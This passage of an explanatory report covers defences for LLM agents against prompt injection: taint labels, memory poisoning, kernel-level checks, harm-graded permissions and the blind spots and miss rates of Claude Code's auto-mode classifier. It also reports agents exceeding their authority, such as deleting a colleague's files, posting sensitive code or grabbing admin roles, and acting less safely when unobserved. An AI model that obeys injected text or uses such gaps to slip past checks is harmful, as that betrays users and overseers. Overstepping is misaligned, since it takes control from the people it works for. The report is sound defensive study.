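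PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the email before opening it. If the user agrees, the software relabels the email as trusted, the context stays clean, and the agent carries out all ten tasks without further approval. Endorsement takes one decision however many consequential actions follow from a piece of text, while individual approval takes one decision per action. If no consequential actions follow, for example because the user only wants to know what the email is about, asking for an endorsement wastes the user's time, so PRUDENTIA can also open the email without one and let the context become tainted.

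Endorsing an email is less safe than approving a payment, where the person sees the amount and the account. The endorsement authorises whatever the agent later finds in the email, including text that a human reader can't see. The campaign that Sublime Security observed in October, with an invoice for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the agent, would be well suited to exploiting this. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work but warn that attackers may try to manipulate what it shows. At a minimum, the screen should display exactly the text that the model will receive.

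PRUDENTIA has no equivalent shortcut for secrets. The user has to approve each disclosure, because whether the agent may reveal a confidential figure depends on the recipient and the occasion.

A company can also decide what a task will require before the agent reads anything. *Context is Key for Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that does this. When a user makes a request, an isolated model receives only the request and other trusted information, such as the list of staff email addresses, and writes a policy for that one task. For "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the policy allowed the agent to send email only from the user's own account, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow the agent to delete anything. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so an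 email the agent reads later cannot change it.

In a small trial with 20 tasks, an agent with Conseca completed an average of 12.0, compared with 14.0 for an agent without a policy and none for an agent that was forbidden to change anything. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

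That exception raises the same problem as the list of ten tasks. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", a policy written before anyone opens the email can't be tailored to what the manager wants. It has to be either broad enough to permit an attack or too narrow for the agent to complete the tasks. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a user who tells an agent to follow an outside document authorises only actions within the scope of that instruction. For the invoice agent, "pay what the supplier's email lists" could authorise payments to the account already on file, up to the amount of the open orders, but not a change of account.

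### Labels that spread

Because the join always picks the more restrictive value, labels can only become stricter as an agent works. Suppose each item the invoice agent reads has a 5 per cent chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. The chance that its context is still trusted after n items is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 per cent after 20 items and 5 per cent after 60. An agent that runs all day will be restricted for most of that time, even if nearly everything it reads is harmless.

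*APPA* (2026) proves more generally that an agent's label can tighten only a limited number of times. Once the agent has no permissions left to lose, further reading changes nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label, which defeats the purpose of labels.

Splitting work between several agents limits the spread of sensitive labels, because each agent has its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents on thousands of randomly generated tasks, without using a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly than when messages passed through intermediaries, which picked up the labels on the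 way. Across nine network layouts, the correlation between this share and the density of direct connections was as strong as −0.96. In tasks where 4 of 20 tool calls were sensitive, routing everything through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the share, compared with direct communication.

Adding agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped without that growth. The invoice agent's company could have one agent read the mailbox and another make payments, with as little text as possible passing between them.

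No layout eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a controlled way to relax labels. Their simulation is pessimistic because it assumes that an agent remembers everything it reads and that nobody ever relaxes a label. Endorsement is one way to relax labels, but it takes a person's time. *APPA* instead lets developers register trusted conversion steps, each of which can restore permission up to a set limit. If a step assigns too generous a label, a call can pass a check that it should have failed.

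Finer labels would also help. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares labelling a whole session with labelling each item separately. A session label is safe but makes interactive agents impractical, because one bad source restricts everything. Meta's Rule of Two also applies to the whole session. Item labels preserve much more freedom, but the software has to work out which source each item came from. An attacker can write text that obscures this, so an item may get a less restrictive label than it should.

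### Influence that tracking misses

How reliably a label stays on paraphrased text depends on how the software assigns labels. One method labels everything the model writes after reading an untrusted page as untrusted. An attacker can't evade this method by rewording, but the method also causes labels to spread. The alternative is to label only output that resembles the untrusted page. This restricts the agent less, but it can miss an attacker's text that the model has summarised or translated, because the output may share no words with the original.

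In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to recover such hidden connections with NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the agent has finished. It first looks for shared words, then compares numerical representations of the text to find similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the untrusted text had been replaced by something neutral. This last step is meant to catch cases where a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool, but none of the result's words appear in the tool call.

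In a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 93.5 per cent of these flows and FIDES detected 54 per cent. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and FIDES raised 106.

The test result probably understates how well FIDES would work as a defence. Cai and colleagues used it as a detector that looks for known paths between tools. On four of the 20 agent frameworks tested, it flagged nothing in any of the 80 scenarios. That accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a problem connecting it to those frameworks than a weakness of the method. In the design that Costa and colleagues describe, a planner that has read a poisoned search result is already tainted, so the trusted-action policy would block the redirected call whatever words it contained. The false alarms are a fairer criticism, since exposure labels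 treat every possible path as a real one, which makes them so restrictive.

NeuroTaint is also a poor replacement for blocking, because it runs only after the agent has acted. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows, mostly where the text had been paraphrased several times, and an attacker who knew this would aim for those cases. It may be more useful for finding which document led to a bad payment.

Exposure labels also don't prevent every leak, because an agent's choice of actions can reveal a secret that never appears in a message. If the invoice agent sends a public reminder only when the company's bank balance is low, anyone who sees the reminder learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues deliberately allow such indirect flows, because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

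Untrusted text can also distort an agent's judgement without causing any forbidden action. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a better review because the paper praises itself. They define the missing property as follows. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and let δ be added text that should make no difference to the right answer. The agent's judgement is sound if

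J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where ⊕ means adding the text to the data. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change which tools the agent calls, but it doesn't guarantee this equation. If the manager asks the invoice agent to recommend the best of three suppliers' offers, a boastful offer could win without breaking a single rule.

### Taint that outlasts a session

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the software stores a note without its label, untrusted text from one session can appear in a later one as the agent's own memory.

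*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested this on five agent designs with long-term memory and four language models. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves this as a fact, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. About 98 per cent of the planted memories were stored, and about 60 per cent later influenced the agent. A false note about a supplier's bank account would pose a similar danger for the invoice agent, and by the time of the payment the suspicious email might no longer be in its context to check.

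Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, analyse the sequence more generally. An agent writes tainted text to a file, a later session loads the file into the model's context, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. They argue that reading the file is the dangerous step, because the file does nothing until a model with powerful tools reads it. Their defence stores the taint label with the file, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and removes high-risk actions once the agent has had to read outside content. In tests on three open-source frameworks, the defence blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated and did not disrupt ordinary work.

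Torres and colleagues propose a different defence, which applies stricter rules to what the agent may save and screens each memory when the agent retrieves it. This sharply reduced the success of their attack with little loss of usefulness. But the screen has to recognise harmful content, which labels don't require.

Permanent labels make the spreading problem worse. An agent that loads all its notes at the start of each session will be tainted every time if even one note is based on an outsider's email. A company can prevent this by labelling each note separately and loading only the notes a task needs, but this risks the labelling errors that *AgentKernel* warns about. Clearing the memory after each session, as Tencent's Agent Runtime does, avoids both problems for notes kept in memory, but not for files the agent has saved elsewhere.

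### Withdrawing permission in the operating system

All of these designs require changes to the agent. Argus, the system presented in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026), can be attached to an existing agent without altering its code. It moves the checks into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or a network connection.

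Argus infers from the user's request which files and internet hosts the agent may use. The administrator adds a list of generally acceptable hosts, such as the download site for Python packages, and at first the agent can connect to all these hosts automatically. If one of its processes reads a sensitive file, such as a store of passwords or access keys, Argus marks the process as tainted, and the mark passes to any process that it starts or sends data to. A tainted process can still connect to hosts that the user's request authorised, but Argus pauses connections to any others, including those on the administrator's list, while a separate language model decides whether the connection fits the request.

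In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent edits the code and downloads a package, which Argus allows. An injected instruction then makes the agent read a cloud access key and try to upload the key to an outside host. Argus pauses the upload, finds no authorisation for it, and ends only the process responsible, so the agent can keep working on the test.

In Argus, an agent's permissions change during a session because of what it has read, while its model and record stay the same. Argus applies a taint that changes these permissions when the agent reads something secret, whereas the trusted-action policy in FIDES responds to text written by an outsider.

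Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus in 126 attack scenarios with real commands, running each scenario five times and counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Argus reduced the attack success rate from 97.3 to 38.9 per cent with GPT-5.1, from 55.9 to 27.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 56.8 to 36.9 per cent with GLM-5.2, and from 8.1 per cent to zero with Claude Opus 4.7. Task completion fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. Argus raised no false alarms with GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.7, but it did so in 27.9 per cent of harmless runs with GLM-5.2.

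These results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of withdrawing permission. They are also much weaker than the zeros that FIDES and PRUDENTIA achieved on other benchmarks. Argus did worst where the attack used the same operations as normal work, such as web requests and file reads, and Argus had to rely on the language model's judgement. It also has a version of label spread. Because a command's output returns to the agent, reading a sensitive file once taints the agent and everything it starts for the rest of the session.

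CaMeL did worse than Argus on the same test with GPT-5.1, stopping 54.8 per cent of attacks compared with 61.1 per cent, and completing 77.0 per cent of tasks compared with 98.2 per cent. Stopping so few attacks is surprising for a system with a formal guarantee. In 15 of the scenarios the attack was part of the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but these can explain at most 15 of its 57 failures. Another possible reason is that the agents worked through a command line. It is much harder to write a precise policy for a tool that can run any command than for one that only sends email.

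### Getting the labels right

A guarantee based on labels is only as reliable as the labels. The safest labels come from records that the attacker can't influence, such as which account created a file. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows why the agent's own judgement is a bad substitute. The paper describes attacks on agents instructed to check for consent whenever someone requested private information. In one attack, the attacker invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent treated this as ordinary teamwork, so it never checked for consent.

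The FlowSeal defence labels each sensitive record by its recorded owner and checks every attempt to write or share data, regardless of how the agent interprets its task. It reduced the leak rate in the shared-document attack from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still relies on a language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, but that model works outside the conversation that the attacker controls.

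Labels also have to distinguish between parts of the same data source. Staff maintain the company's ledger, but outsiders can write into it through a payment's description field, as in the Bunq test, so the whole ledger should not be labeled as trusted. FIDES can label each field of a record separately, so the amount and the date could be trusted while the description stays untrusted. PRUDENTIA used the same approach on WASP, where it treated a web page's buttons as trusted but not users' posts. Someone has to choose the labels for every data source, and one mislabeled field could let an attacker's text reach the planner.

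Another weakness of CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA is that they all assume tools work only as described. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 42,447 agent add-ons. A malicious add-on could return an attacker's text labelled as trusted, or leak data without making a call that the software checks.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works and found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain of provenance from source to action. They also found few reports of systems protecting their records against later tampering. Such protection matters if a company wants to rely on a label that is months old.

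An accurate source label can still lead an agent to trust an attacker. If an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox, his emails come from the supplier's real account, and a company that labels that account as trusted will let them change the agent's plan. Trusting a source only for particular purposes is safer. The agent could then use a supplier's email to match an invoice to an order, but never to change where the money goes.

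## Limiting an agent by how much harm an action could do

A payment can be wrong even if all the data behind it is trusted, and a provenance label does not limit the loss. A company can also let the agent take actions that could do little harm and require approval for the rest. This doesn't require estimating how likely a mistake or an attack is, but a person or program has to grade each action's potential harm before the agent takes it.

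### Grading an action

Published scales mostly use the same few factors. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by whether anyone can undo it, whether its effects reach people other than the user, and whether it gives somebody lasting access. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) also consider how vulnerable the affected people are, how many other systems depend on what the action changes, and whether anyone can intervene before it takes effect.

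*AgentTrust* (2026) combines such factors step by step. An action's grade starts at "high" if undoing it would take outside help, such as a backup. The grade rises one level each time the action's reach widens, for example from the project folder to the operating system, and another level if the action involves passwords or access keys. Actions with low grades are approved, those with medium grades trigger a warning, and those with high grades are blocked. Sending a password or key to an outsider is always blocked.

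For the invoice agent, the main factors might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Whom does it affect? | How sensitive is the data? | Where does it go? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft an invoice record | Yes, by deleting the draft | One clerk | Low | The company's own system |
| Pay an open invoice | Often, if the supplier refunds it | One supplier | Moderate | An account on file |
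| Pay a new account | Rarely | The company | Moderate | An account nobody has checked |
| Email out the supplier list | No | Every supplier | High, because of the bank details | Outside the company |

A company has to grade each tool call by its details, because the same tool can do both harmless and harmful things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades a bulk deletion higher if it has no filter. The kind of action can matter more than the level of autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. It rates a read-only agent that works without supervision as less risky, based on actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

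The harm an action could do can depend on where it sends data. Programmers use the command "git push" to upload code to a shared repository. Pushing confidential code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one leaks it. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs. Anthropic's rules allow pushing confidential code to a private repository, but not passwords or personal data.

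### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode, the setting in which none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks succeeded, is a detailed public example of limits that depend on stakes. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of November 2026, gives a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies usually decides:

1. The user or the company can write rules that always block, always allow or always ask about certain actions. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
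2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead, apart from a few protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Edits inside the project skip the classifier because a programmer can review them later and restore an earlier version. The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only "yes" or "no" on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is "yes", the model reasons about the same material in a second stage before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second adds little overhead.

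The classifier has to distinguish destinations inside the company from those outside it. By default it trusts only the project folder and the repositories connected to that folder when the session started, so an agent can't make a destination trusted by connecting it partway through. A company can add its own repositories, storage and web domains by describing them in plain language. Listing a storage site lets the agent send data there but not delete what is already there. Anthropic makes the classifier ignore such settings in the project's own files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions.

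Auto mode has two kinds of block. A hard denial, which by default covers sending company data to outsiders, applies even if the user asks for the action. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A soft denial covers destructive actions such as a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The user can lift it by naming the exact action, including the branch, so "you can force-push" is too vague.

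Users can also tighten the limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". But the classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation at each check, so a restriction is lost if compaction removes the message that states it. Summer Yue's agent probably lost her instruction to wait in this way. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for any action the agent must never take.

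### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, because an agent could argue that a deletion is safe or that the user has already approved it.

Anthropic also removes tool results from the classifier's input, because an attacker's text would enter through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the company's access keys to an outside web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's command to send the keys, and nothing the user requested would require that command.

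Under this design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic tried including the prose and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Later versions give it a few facts that ordinary software collects, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

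The agent has to read tool results, so a separate probe screens them first. If a web page looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and follow the user's request. An attacker has to get past both the probe and a classifier that never receives the text.

### How often it is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
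| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Leaks missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms in the 10,000 calls, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The false-negative rate of 17 per cent is the most relevant figure for ordinary mistakes, because it was measured on actions from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

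Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic's main change was to give the classifier more information about the repository it was protecting. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7 per cent figure does not estimate the miss rate in normal use.

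A miss rate per action also understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 7 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20 per cent in three attempts (1 − 0.93³) and 77 per cent in twenty (1 − 0.93²⁰). The real figures are probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one version of an action will often block the next.

Auto mode limits such retries by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The March version ended the run if no user was there to ask. According to the November documentation, an unattended agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

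### What the user agreed to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force push. Approval of one action doesn't cover the next similar one either. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

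The classifier can judge danger from the command itself, but users often put only part of what they consent to in writing. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, extent or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, partly because 36.8 per cent of all changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command for a task was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had allowed.

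*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's permission checker approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93 per cent and Qwen Code's 80 per cent. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old test files but didn't say whose, and the agent chose a colleague's.

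Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A checker could not have known these rules, but it could have sent the action back to the user. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. On the same actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the tasks with these limits, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

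A stronger checking model helped much less than the added sentences. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. The added sentences were complete because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key, and a manager's instructions won't always be. Still, writing down the limits seems more useful than switching to a stronger checker. For the invoice agent, "pay whatever falls due this week" could become "pay invoices due by Friday that match an open order, to accounts on file, up to €5,000 each".

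A reviewer that grades actions by harm can also approve ones that the user hasn't authorised. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex's reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. In one of the tests with stated limits, the reviewer rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. Deleting a colleague's file without permission is still wrong even if there is a backup, so a company should check permission and harm separately.

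### Stakes without an attacker

Limits based on potential harm also apply when no outsider is involved. In one long session at Anthropic, auto mode caught an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. It also caught another agent that chose a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing data.

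*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of AuthorizationBench, the test in which agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. The researchers expanded 44 documented cases of an agent exceeding its authority into the 286 tasks by varying the setting, the harm and the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as finishing it, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

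The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, but every task can be finished without them. A simulated user answers questions but doesn't volunteer information. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. A language model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best configuration to 26.6 per cent for the worst.

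In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious injections (17.6 per cent). Another 91 pairs varied whether overstepping would directly harm safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of tasks with such harm and 20.8 per cent of tasks without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These agents can't be relied on to become more careful as the stakes rise, so a company needs a check outside the agent. But 36.6 per cent of the oversteps came from tasks without direct harm, and a limit based only on stakes would probably allow many of those.

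Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the framework and the type of task, though it may be partly because careful agents are more likely to ask. The tasks were short, and the judge counted only forbidden actions listed in advance, so the study could have missed other kinds of overstepping.

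Agents may act less safely when nobody can intervene. Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that the agent's action would take effect without review. In 45 of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, it acted unsafely in the rewritten one. In one rewritten scenario, the user approved sharing customers' personal data in advance and then became unavailable. Some people would count that approval as permission, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But an agent that relies on someone catching its mistakes needs tighter limits when it runs unattended, such as overnight.

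### Many small steps

Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to €1,000 without approval. A fraudster who gets it to pay fifty invoices of €990 collects €49,500, even though every payment is within the limit. Splitting work between agents can have a similar effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that a team can carry out an action that no single member can take.

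*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* addresses this by reserving its highest grade for sequences of consequential actions that become more severe, such as copying data out and then deleting the original. That helps with grading an attack afterwards, but the fifty equal payments would not get the highest grade because they don't become more severe. A company could instead cap the total that the agent pays each day without approval. The most it could lose is then the daily cap multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice the fraud. With a cap of €5,000 and three days, the loss can't exceed €15,000, however the fraudster divides it up.

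Damage to code is harder to add up. An agent might edit a build file inside the project so that the company's servers send out a password the next time they build the software. Auto mode's classifier doesn't check the edit itself. Anthropic now has the classifier look for such changes when the agent saves them to the project's history or uploads them, before the servers run them. This closes one route, but only if the classifier recognizes what the code will do later.

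### When the agent misstates the stakes

An attacked agent may make an action look less harmful than it is, for example by delegating it to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a harmful task can appear fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier reviews the task before the second agent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's real request, and reviews the work again at the end.

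A command can also be misleading even if nobody intends it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes only old build files in one project but the source code and its whole history in another. A checker that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

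Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the workspace, switches off the network and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which outside addresses it tries to contact. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

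Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Of the dangerous tasks, 62.7 per cent ended in harm with auto mode's own classifier, compared with 6.9 per cent when Caper replaced it. Both used an OpenAI model as the checker, so the 62.7 per cent figure may not match auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

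Observing an action's effects helps the checker avoid blocking the harmless twins. In Wu and colleagues' own test framework, a checker blocked 61.8 per cent of them without the report of effects and 1.0 per cent with it. When the model predicted the effects instead, the checker prevented about as much harm but still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. Caper has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it, for example by writing code that does no harm during a test run.

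An agent can't do a trial run of an action that can't be reversed, such as a bank transfer. But the potential harm of a transfer is easier to grade than that of a shell command, because the call includes the amount and the account number. An attacked agent could still describe a stranger's account as an existing supplier's, so the program that enforces the limit should ignore the description and look up the account number in the ledger.

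## Threat levels set from outside the agent

A misdirected payment of €2,000 costs a company as much in a quiet month as it did in the first week of August, when fraudsters sent more than a million fake executive emails to accounts payable staff. Limits based on stakes alone would therefore be the same in both periods, even though an attack was more likely in August. A company could also set a threat level and tighten its invoice agent's limits when an attack becomes more likely. The simplest way is to set the level without involving the agent. A manager can choose it, an administrator can fix it for a whole department, or a monitoring service can change it when attacks become more common.

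### Access rules that depend on circumstances

Conventional software has used rules of this kind for years. In attribute-based access control, a program checks the facts, or attributes, of each request against a written policy. NIST computer scientists Ferraiolo and Chandramouli told Daly in *Active Cyber Interviews NIST Scientists on the Next Generation Access Control Standard* that attributes can describe the user, the object requested and the environment. Environmental attributes can include the time of day, the network and the current threat level. Each rule is a logical test, such as "a clerk may open supplier records from the office network while the threat level is below high". If any condition is false, the program refuses, however urgently the clerk needs the record.

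Many websites use risk-based authentication, which scores how suspicious a login is from features such as the device, network address, country and time. One way to calculate the score is to divide each feature's frequency among all logins by its frequency among the customer's own past logins, then multiply the results. If 2 per cent of all logins come from Portugal but only 0.1 per cent of this customer's do, a login from Portugal contributes a factor of 20. A low score requires only the password, a middling score also requires a code from the customer's phone, and a high score blocks the login. An agent's request for approval is like the request for a code, and it interrupts honest users much less than a refusal would.

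Unlike the previous two methods, risk-adaptable access control (RAdAC) considers how much someone needs the access. It grew out of US military plans for a worldwide information network, in which withholding a document could be as dangerous as leaking it. In the slides *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, McGraw (2009) asks whether accomplishing the mission matters more than preserving the security controls on information. The paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes a model that considers operational need and security risk in every decision and weights them according to the situation. NIST's *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* lists inputs including the user's identity, the mission need, the strength of the login method, the security of the connection and the user's location.

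A simple way to write the rule is to allow an action if

w × N > (1 − w) × R

where N is the need, R is the risk and w is the weight that the situation gives to need. Suppose a payment scores 6 out of 10 for need and 5 for risk. With equal weights, 3.0 is greater than 2.5, so the agent may pay. If a wave of fraud leads the company to lower w to 0.4, the comparison is 2.4 against 3.0, and the agent has to ask.

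An emergency can also loosen limits under RAdAC. A military unit under attack may need a map so badly that its commanders accept a greater risk of a leak. This gives attackers a reason to fake need. The August emails pressed staff to pay quickly, and a company that counted the sender's urgency as need would have relaxed its checks on those very messages. Someone other than the person asking for the money has to estimate the need.

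RAdAC was also hard to build. Gregory and Loscocco of the National Security Agency wrote in *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls* that commonly deployed systems could not reliably support it. Software that checks an agent's tool calls one by one makes enforcement easier today, but someone still has to supply N, R and w.

### Alerts that stayed on

A threat level can stay elevated when nobody has a reason to lower it, as the best-known public one did. In March 2002 the US government introduced a scale of terrorism risk with five colours: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The level started at yellow, the middle of the scale, and never went lower.

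The US government raised the threat level for the whole country to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, and each time returned it to yellow within about a month. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, the government put flights from Britain on red for a few days and the rest of commercial aviation on orange. Aviation then stayed on orange until the government abolished the scale in April 2011, so by 2010 a passenger at an airport could not tell from the colour whether that day was more dangerous than any other.

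Incentives probably explain much of this. An official who lowers an alert the week before an attack will be blamed, while leaving it raised burdens millions of people a little each. An administrator who sets the threat level for a company's agents has a similar incentive, since the clerks have to deal with the extra approvals. The system that replaced the colours gave each alert an end date, so officials had to decide whether to extend it. A company could likewise let a raised level lapse after two days unless someone presents new evidence. An attacker might wait for it to lapse, so the normal level has to be safe enough to return to.

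### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that works like a threat level with two positions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as meant for a small group of people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most users. OpenAI first offered it to businesses, schools and healthcare organisations, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

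Lockdown Mode protects against data theft by prompt injection. An injected instruction can make a model send a web request that carries private data to an attacker's server. Lockdown Mode blocks the routes by which data could leave, so it doesn't have to recognise every wording an attacker might try. For example, ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves the company's network. OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning they apply every time, whatever the model has read or concluded.

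Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT considerably less capable. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing, and ordinary answers may not show images. ChatGPT can't download files, use agent mode or run deep research, which compiles long reports from the web. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when either conflicts with its protections. Users can still upload files, generate images and keep ChatGPT's memory switched on.

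A company couldn't run its invoice agent with all of these restrictions, but administrators of managed workspaces can choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises that before allowing an action that changes something, they should be confident that no malicious outsider can see the result. By that test, the agent could save a draft in the company's own accounts but couldn't comment on a public web page. If an employee's Lockdown Mode role restricts a feature that another of their roles permits, the restriction applies.

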